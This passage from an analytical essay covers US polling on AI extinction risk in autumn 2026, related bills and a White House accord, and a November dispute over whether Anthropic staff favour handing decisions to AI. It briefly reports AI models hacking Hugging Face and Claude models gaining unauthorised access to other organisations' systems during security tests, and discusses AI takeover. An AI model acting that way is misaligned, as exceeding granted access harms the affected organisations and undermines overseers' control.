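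The AI researcher Gary Marcus took cyberattacks and disinformation seriously but said he knew of no realistic way for AI to kill everyone. His objection still allows for safety rules, but ones aimed mainly at people who misuse AI.

On 14 September, President Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. He also opposed a slowdown because he thought it would give China an advantage. That second objection is to the remedy, so someone who believed everything in Hubinger's post could share it.

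Hubinger's number may have caused more alarm than he intended. Axios suggested that people inside an AI company can use a 10% chance of doom to express great uncertainty, but to outsiders it sounds like Boeing's head of safety announcing that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. AI Impacts had found that citing experts' estimates did little to raise the public's own estimates. Perhaps a figure is more frightening when it comes from someone building the technology.

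### The autumn polls

Pollsters began asking Americans about the danger within a week. The table gives the main results, with the questions paraphrased. The Politico figures come from The Express Tribune, with one addition from Landymore (2026), *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. The AP-NORC figures come from the Associated Press's report, Ortutay and Sanders (2026), *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. The others come from CBS News and the Quinnipiac University Poll.

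| Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Politico, 13–15 September, 2,064 adults online | How great is the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity? | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate, 22% very small or none |
| Politico | Should developers pause because AI is already "good enough", or continue because of the benefits? | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| Politico | Do AI leaders who warn of extinction mean it? | About half said yes, 26% called it marketing |
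| CBS News, published 18 September, US public | Would AI act on its own to harm people, and what should happen to development? | Most worried that it would, and the public preferred slowing to stopping |
| Quinnipiac, published 30 September, US adults | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | 38% very, 35% somewhat, 25% not so or not at all |
| Quinnipiac | What should AI companies do about the pace? | 30% stop until somebody can evaluate safety, 47% slow down |
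| Quinnipiac | Should companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development? | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| Quinnipiac | How much do you trust the leaders of AI companies? | 3% a lot, 21% some, 29% not so much, 45% not at all |
| AP-NORC, published 8 October, US adults | How fast is AI developing? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| AP-NORC | How important is it that the government keep AI under human control? | About 80% extremely or very important |

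Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) almost certainly reports the Politico poll rather than a separate survey, since it appeared the same day and Politico's figures of 17%, 20% and 26% add up to 63%. The word "fear" is also stronger than the answers support. Only 37% called the risk significant or almost certain, and the other 26% called it moderate, which a person can do without being afraid.

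Politico's question about a pause gave a reason for each choice, which may have affected the answers. Someone tired of new AI products could agree that AI is already good enough without thinking about extinction. AP-NORC asked about speed without proposing a remedy, so the 64% who think AI is developing too fast could disagree about what to do.

Politico found that 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk, as did 60% of Trump's voters. So most of the president's supporters rejected his view that the danger was a hoax. They were more divided about the remedy. 44% wanted a pause and 40% wanted to continue, but a gap that small in a subgroup could be due to chance. Harris voters preferred a pause by 58% to 28%.

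Trump's argument about China also seems to have limited appeal. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly under half of adults considered it highly important for the government to promote competition with China, far fewer than wanted it to keep AI under human control or protect workers, which had about equal support. Sixty-seven per cent disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, but few people thought either party had an advantage on it.

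Quinnipiac also found that 52% of respondents were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing so by themselves. This supports critics who think warnings about rogue AI neglect what people will do with AI. It doesn't show how the public would rank a dictatorship against an AI takeover, because harm by people could mean anything from fraud to a coup. The question also didn't separate how likely the harms are from how bad they would be.

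Few of these results can be compared with earlier ones. Quinnipiac found that 73% were concerned about human survival, while YouGov (2023) found 46% of 20,810 adults very or somewhat concerned in April 2023, but the two polls asked different questions. YouGov asked about AI wiping out humanity, and Quinnipiac asked whether future systems could potentially threaten survival, which takes less worry to agree with. YouGov's own comparison between 2023 and 2026 is safer, and it showed a large rise among liberals and none among conservatives.

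Quinnipiac's question about AI in daily life is the best check on the effect of September's events, because Quinnipiac had also asked it in March. In March, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good, up 11 points in a year, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In September, 53% did. Opinion of AI had therefore worsened well before Coxon resigned and did not worsen further on this measure, although people could become much more worried about extinction without changing their minds about AI in daily life.

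None of these questions was about Coxon, Hubinger or Marks, so the polls don't show whether the public thought Coxon was expert or honest. Trust in the leaders of AI companies was low, but Coxon was attacking those leaders, so distrust of them may have helped him.

### The White House accord, the proposed ban and the elections

Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence by 9 September, the day after Coxon's post. He and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act that month. It would pause advanced development and outlaw superintelligent AI, along with systems that show certain traits thought to lead to it. Staff are unlikely to have drafted the bill in one day, so the post probably did not inspire it, though it may have brought it attention. In November Casar gave priority to a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence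 Act had not become law by early December.

More moderate proposals also got some help. Representative Lori Trahan mentioned the resignations of safety researchers when she promoted the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would set up oversight of advanced models. Senator Chris Van Hollen called for mandatory safeguards and testing.

The White House chose a voluntary approach. On 29 September, two weeks after his remark about a hoax, President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, so the title does not mean that Trump had accepted the researchers' forecast. Under the first deadlines, which Reuters reported on 3 December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls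 were due by 31 January 2027.

This is some progress towards what the public wanted, since an outside auditor might notice problems that a company wants to hide. But 86% of Quinnipiac's respondents had supported requiring companies to meet independent standards, and a company can leave a voluntary accord. Hiring an auditor also does not slow AI development. Trump told foreign leaders on 19 November that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

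Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections. Candidates of both parties had campaigned on AI, but the law firm WilmerHale's account emphasises jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Transformer, an AI policy publication, judged that AI seemed to have decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also said that pro-safety campaign groups had done well, industry-backed ones had done poorly, and a strong federal law had become much more likely. Such a law would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

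### Rival causes

Several other things could have produced the same concern and policies, most obviously the behaviour of the AI models themselves. OpenAI models had hacked Hugging Face over the summer, and on 9 September, the day after Coxon's post, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Marks cited such hacks in his thread. The Hugging Face incident had alarmed people in Engagious' focus groups in August, before any of the three researchers spoke out.

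People inside the industry had been asking for a slowdown for months. In July, about 1,400 employees of AI companies signed a letter urging the American government to build tools for pacing AI development. Nolan reports that the letter was part of the reason OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause some training while they investigated the incidents, although OpenAI began training a more powerful model on 28 August. On 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay in favour of slowing down. A few days after Coxon resigned, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading American companies to cooperate on a slowdown. Elon Musk and Sam Altman endorsed the idea before any of the polls in the table were taken.

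Amodei's appeal is more likely than Coxon's post to have influenced the accord, because he and Altman ran companies whose signatures the White House needed. But Amodei may have been responding to the alarm over his employees' statements, in which case the post could have had an indirect effect. Nobody outside Anthropic can easily tell whether he would have published the essay that week anyway.

Public anger about data centres probably helped too. Lichtenberg reports that opposition to them became a majority view in February and March 2026. By September, 77% of people surveyed by Reuters/Ipsos were worried about higher electricity prices, and Gallup found that at least 71% opposed a data centre in their own area. Gallup also found that attitudes to AI in general became less favourable during 2026, especially among young adults. Many people therefore already had a grievance against AI companies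 when Coxon told them the companies were also gambling with their lives.

Sharma's resignation is a rough test of how much the circumstances mattered. He had left the same company seven months earlier with a similar warning, which received less than a hundredth of the views that Coxon's did. However, Coxon had an exclusive story in the Wall Street Journal, a day of television interviews and the support of senior colleagues, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of these advantages from that of the change in public mood. Lichtenberg adds that luck may have played a part. Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein use the term "availability cascade" for the process in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. A post that gets an early push can then reach far more people than an equally good one that does not.

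The three researchers were responsible for a large share of the attention that extinction received in the week of 8 September. Politicians and officials responded to Coxon by name or mentioned his resignation, and journalists who had never covered AI began to ask what to do about it. His post and Hubinger's reply probably also raised public concern somewhat, as extinction messages have done in controlled experiments, but no pollster asked the same question about extinction just before and just after 8 September. There is no good evidence that their statements caused the accord or changed the election results.

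## The November 2026 dispute over handing decisions to AI

Coxon, Hubinger and Marks signed their September warnings, but the opinion reported in November came from unnamed sources, who attributed it to other people at Anthropic. On 25 November, Mills (2026) wrote in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that many people at Anthropic shared "a common view" that people should let superintelligent AI make some of their decisions for them. She linked the view to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, who rejected it within hours.

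The belief that humanity will, or should, choose to let AI direct its future already had a nickname, "handoverism". Parekh (2026) noted in *AI* that the venture capitalist Bill Gurley had brought the word to a much larger audience on 16 November, three days before Anthropic's shares began trading.

An AI takeover happens against human wishes, whereas a handover is supposed to be voluntary. But the difference depends on whose wishes count. If a company gave its AI control of society while most people objected, those people could fairly call it a takeover.

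### The report and its sources

Mills relied on "people familiar with internal discussions" and did not say how many there were. She called the view common in her opening but later described it as a consensus "among some employees", which could mean a dozen people or most of the company. Those employees thought humanity "will — and in many cases should —" hand over authority, but a person can expect that to happen without wanting it to.

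She also explained that supporters think it becomes irrational, perhaps even unethical, to refuse to give AI control once it can cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person. They compare this with self-driving cars, which they think people ought to use once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers. The comparison works best for decisions whose results can be counted, such as crashes. Nobody has a similar measure for good government. A city that regrets allowing driverless cars can also ban them again, but it might be impossible to remove a superintelligent ruler.

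To show that Amodei shared this outlook, Mills cited four of his public remarks:

- In a New York Times interview in February 2026, he said "we really want to turn it over" to AI when lives or safety are at stake, though society would need time to adapt.
- The same month he told CBS that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first.
- In November 2024 he said that AI systems would come to lead research projects, much as a professor directs graduate students now.
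- In his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", he described one possible economy in which AI systems would distribute resources according to what they thought worth rewarding in people.

Only the first statement expresses a plain preference for giving decisions to AI, and it covers a limited class of decisions. The remark about weapons depends on what an enemy does, the one about research is a prediction, and the essay describes a possibility. Mills also reported that Amodei had said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if humans made worse decisions. Someone who says that does not think refusing AI control is irrational.

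Her most colourful evidence was an old slide, made public in a lawsuit, that described Anthropic's vision of a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". It is unclear who wrote it or how seriously they meant it.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often argued publicly for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. The statement concerned policy and did not contradict a claim about what some employees believe.

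### Amodei's denial

Amodei replied on X that he did not think people should "surrender human free will" to AI and that it was "absurd" to suggest he did. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted AI to remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He compared the question with the old argument about autocracy, where a dictator might decide things faster but that would not justify giving up self-determination. His objection therefore did not depend on believing that AI would govern badly.

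Amodei mainly argued that Axios had confused the question of whether AI should govern society with whether it should carry out a particular task from beginning to end. He called the first "a terrible idea", according to Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*. He thought more automation of tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software would often save lives, but he said companies might need to slow or stop some uses of AI to give workers time to adapt.

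The distinction is useful, but some tasks are also ways of governing, such as deciding which prisoners get parole or allocating a hospital budget. People can also keep formal authority but lose the ability to use it. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's fear that in five to twenty years people "will just have no idea what is happening anymore" in finance, politics or science.

Building the next AI model is the hardest case, since whoever builds it shapes everything it later does. Amodei accepted that AI's role in this work might need limits and said Anthropic did not expect it to be safe for Claude to build new frontier models fully autonomously. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), a story from the news agency AFP published in The Straits Times, notes that he did not say where those limits should be, and that Anthropic had told investors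 each version of Claude "directly accelerates development of the next".

Amodei did not discuss the earlier remarks that Axios had cited, so critics could keep quoting them. Axios stood by its report, and a spokesperson told Castro that the report "speaks for itself" and had covered Anthropic's response at length. Both sides could be right, because Amodei's denial concerned only his own beliefs, and some employees may favour a handover that their chief executive opposes.

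People who follow AI safety closely were divided over the denial. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, called the Axios framing uncharitable at best, because AI systems already make some decisions whenever they write code for someone. He said the denial matched Amodei's other public statements as far as he knew. But Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argued that support for a handover could reasonably be inferred from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders.

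Bertrand Russell's denials failed because people could look up what he had written. Amodei's record mostly supports him, but it cannot satisfy a critic who thinks he says something different in private. He also cannot easily rebut anonymous colleagues, because there is no original statement to check.

### Rivals, allies and their interests

The executives Mills quoted against the supposed Anthropic view all worked for the company's competitors. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had written on 22 November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". He was reacting to Anthropic's breakthrough on a famous mathematical problem.

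Sam Altman of OpenAI had said earlier in the month that he wanted people to have agency over the future. He also imagined telling the public that AI would cure cancer but they would "lose all agency and control and voice", and called this "a terrible sales pitch". That is a judgement about whether people would accept the bargain, which is separate from whether it is a good one. At a New York Times conference he went further and called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", the same words Amodei used about handing over government. Neither Wang nor Altman named Anthropic.

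Amodei accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, quotes his complaint that they repeat slogans such as "human control and agency" without "actually doing anything different in their products". His complaint is fair, since OpenAI and Meta are also building systems that work with less and less supervision. But Amodei had a commercial interest too. Anthropic had gone public less than a week earlier, and its shares fell below their first-day price on the day he replied.

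Constantin reports that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, sided with Amodei against the slogans. Microsoft has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI and builds its own models, so it is hard to say which side his interests favored. Elon Musk, who also competes with Anthropic, reposted Amodei's statement with the word "Interesting". Musk has long predicted that superintelligence will leave humans "like pet Labradors", a bleaker forecast than anything Mills attributed to Amodei.

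Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former White House adviser on AI, made the fullest argument against a handover in *The Silent Consensus* (2026), which he adapted from a lecture he gave at Harvard in October. OpenAI published it on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's stock market debut, with a note that the views were his own. The timing may have been a coincidence, since he had given the lecture almost four weeks earlier.

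According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball said that people in the industry mostly expect AI to become better than humans at running companies and governments, and therefore to take them over. He said, "I despise the silent consensus," and stressed that people agree because they think this outcome is inevitable, not necessarily because they think it is good.

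Ball cited employment as evidence against inevitability. Someone who held this view five or ten years ago, and learned what AI can do today, would probably have predicted far more joblessness than there is. This is a reason to doubt forecasts about speed, but it is weaker evidence about what happens once AI can do nearly everything better than people. Ball admitted that he could be wrong. He said that if companies run entirely by AI began to beat human competitors, many basic principles of liberalism might have to be abandoned.

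Amodei had made a similar complaint about fatalism in January, calling the idea that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". The two men are closer on this point than the November dispute suggests.

Ball's account of who held the consensus also changed. In the lecture, as the Crimson reported it, he attributed the consensus to the AI industry, which includes OpenAI. Speaking to Mills, he called it "an extraordinarily common view in AI safety circles", though he added that not everyone there thinks it is good. The second description puts more of the blame on safety advocates. Mowshowitz noted that Jan Leike, a prominent alignment researcher who had left OpenAI for Anthropic, disavowed the consensus. Mowshowitz also suspected that the view Axios attributed to "top AI executives" was largely a line that OpenAI had been promoting.

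Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland and a possible Democratic candidate for president in 2028, put the objection in religious terms. He said on Axios's own interview programme that in the Book of Genesis God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents". Mills quoted him in her report, so the report cannot have prompted his remarks. His remarks suggest that a politician looking for a national audience saw an advantage in opposing a handover.

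### From "some decision-making power" to "free will"

Mills wrote that the employees wanted to hand over some decisions, and that their critics said this would start a slide towards losing free will. Her headline, "AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will", included the loss of free will but not the slide towards it. BNN Bloomberg then ran AFP's account of the denial under a headline that omitted both the slide and "free will", *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ to AI* (2026).

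| What people said or believed | A later version |
|---|---|
| Some employees: people should hand over "some decision-making power" | Axios's headline: "surrendering human free will" |
| Amodei: AI will lead research projects as professors do now | The Straits Times: AI systems "will be the leaders", with no mention of research |
| Amodei: in one possible economy, AI distributes resources | Mills, in her summary: he said AI should "potentially distribute economic resources" |
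| Amodei: people should not "surrender human free will" | BNN Bloomberg's headline: he denies wanting humans to "surrender" |

In the second row, a small cut changed the meaning most. A scientist who expects AI to run laboratories is making a fairly ordinary forecast in 2026, but when the mention of laboratories is removed, he seems to be predicting that machines will command the human race. In the third row, a possibility partly became a recommendation, although Mills described it accurately later in the same article.

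The phrase "free will" also made the report easier to deny. A passenger in a driverless car has handed over many decisions and still has free will, so Amodei could reject the headline while agreeing with much of what his employees supposedly thought. It would have been more useful to ask which decisions he would give to AI, who would have to consent, and whether people could take the decisions back.

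Anyone who denied the accusation also had to repeat it. Castro's headline avoided this by describing Amodei as someone who "warns against handing human control over to AI". Someone who saw only that headline would have learned nearly the opposite of what an Axios reader learned that morning.

VICE exaggerated Yudkowsky's plan, but readers could check his essay and see that he had proposed airstrikes. Careful wording would have helped Amodei less, because he had never made the disputed statement. Philosophical arguments can be distorted too. Davidson's argument that a human dictator could be worse than an AI one is easy to shorten into a wish for AI rule, although he proposes ways to prevent both.

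### Rankings among safety advocates

Some people near the dispute ranked outcomes explicitly. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo 2026), published two weeks before the Axios report, quotes an employee of a large AI company who expected a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. He told Teslo that this was not the outcome he preferred, but that it was "still much better" than his greatest fear, that everyone might die.

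His ranking resembles Russell's preference for communist rule over extinction and has the same weakness of assuming there is no third outcome. The employee thought nobody could now stop superintelligence. Mowshowitz also dislikes the idea of a handover, but thinks every alternative is at least as bad except not building superintelligence. So the two disagree mainly about whether a halt is possible.

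Teslo also discusses the blogger Scott Alexander, who described several forms a handover might take. He favoured a godlike AI that would choose its own direction and humanity's, but only if people were first satisfied that it was fully aligned. Teslo asks how anyone could establish that. If no one could, Alexander's preference would have no practical effect. A reader told only that he wants AI to rule could easily miss this.

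Williams cites an estimate by Teslo that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports a handover. She had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks when she published her essay. The figure would also depend heavily on whether "support" includes people like the employee, who expected a handover without wanting one.

Hendrycks (2026), another safety advocate, made the harshest attack on safety-minded people at AI companies in *Suicidal Compassion*, published on 9 September. He argued that utilitarians at these companies, who judge actions by the total wellbeing they produce, imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to get it. Amodei had signed the one-sentence statement that Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety published in 2023. Hendrycks has also advised Musk's xAI, a competitor of Anthropic.

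The worry is reasonable, as a hypothetical example illustrates. Suppose a good human future is worth 100 points and a universe of happy AIs is worth 10,000. If humanity had to choose now between a safe human future and a gamble on the universe of happy AIs, the gamble would have the higher expected value at any risk of extinction below 99%, because a 1% chance of 10,000 points is worth 100.

The best answer comes from utilitarians themselves, who say nobody has to choose now. Suppose that waiting a century would cut the risk of losing everything from 10% to 9%, and that civilisation could otherwise last a billion years. The wait would use up a ten-millionth of that time, and the lower risk would be worth about 100,000 times as much as the time lost. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this argument in 2003, calculating that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay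 of more than ten million years. A consistent utilitarian who wants a universe of happy AIs should therefore be among the strongest supporters of a slowdown.

This answer doesn't fully remove the worry. People who believe a rival will build superintelligence anyway may think their own delay would achieve nothing. And someone who counts happy AIs as full replacements for humans would not see human extinction as losing everything. Even that person should want to avoid an uncontrolled AI, because there is little reason to expect it to fill the universe with happy minds, or with minds at all. Hubinger, in his September post, and the employee Teslo quoted both treated extinction as a disaster, which is evidence about real motives.

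The accusation is likely to be effective whether or not it is justified. In the experiments on sacrifice, people distrusted those who would harm some people for the greater good, so an advocate may lose trust just because a colleague has called them a utilitarian.

### Polls and politics by early December

A poll by Blue Rose Research, a firm that works mainly for Democrats, suggests how the public would react to someone who favoured a handover. Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, reports the answers of slightly more than 2,000 Americans, chosen to represent the adult population:

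| Position | Share |
|---|---|
| Oppose legal rights for AI | 72% |
| Want humans to make all major decisions | 68% |
| Have a negative view of a future run by AI | 67% |
| Oppose a world without work | 65% |
| Reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% |
| Would push a button to stop AI from advancing | 58% |
| Want no superintelligent AI agents to exist | 45% |

These questions described futures that AI companies call success, in which humanity survives. Teslo concludes that the companies are asking people to accept something like Hubinger's 10% chance of extinction for a future they don't want. If a world like today's is worth 100 to someone and an AI-run world only 80, the gamble is worth 0.9 × 80 = 72, and that person should refuse it even at zero risk. However, the poll measured how many people disliked each future, not how strongly they disliked it or what they would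 accept in return for cures and wealth.

In the experiments, listeners lost trust mainly in speakers they disagreed with. If that holds generally, most of the country would lose trust in an advocate who was thought to want AI to rule. Amodei has said he opposes government by AI, which is the majority view. Most people may disagree with his wish to hand life-critical cases to AI, depending on whether they count those as major decisions.

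It is too early to measure how the dispute affected opinion. Teslo published the poll on 28 November, three days after the Axios report, so most or all of the respondents had probably answered before the report appeared. The five national polls that Hendrix (2026) compared in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* were older still, and found that between 55% and 77% of adults thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down. No pollster appears to have asked, before or after the report, whether people trusted Amodei. The fall in Anthropic's share price is no substitute for such a poll, because the stock had already had an unsteady first week.

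No bill, hearing or official inquiry appears to have resulted from the dispute by 5 December, ten days after it began. The newly elected Congress would not meet until January. If Blue Rose repeats its question about who should make major decisions, the change since November will give a first indication of the dispute's effect, although much else will have happened in between.
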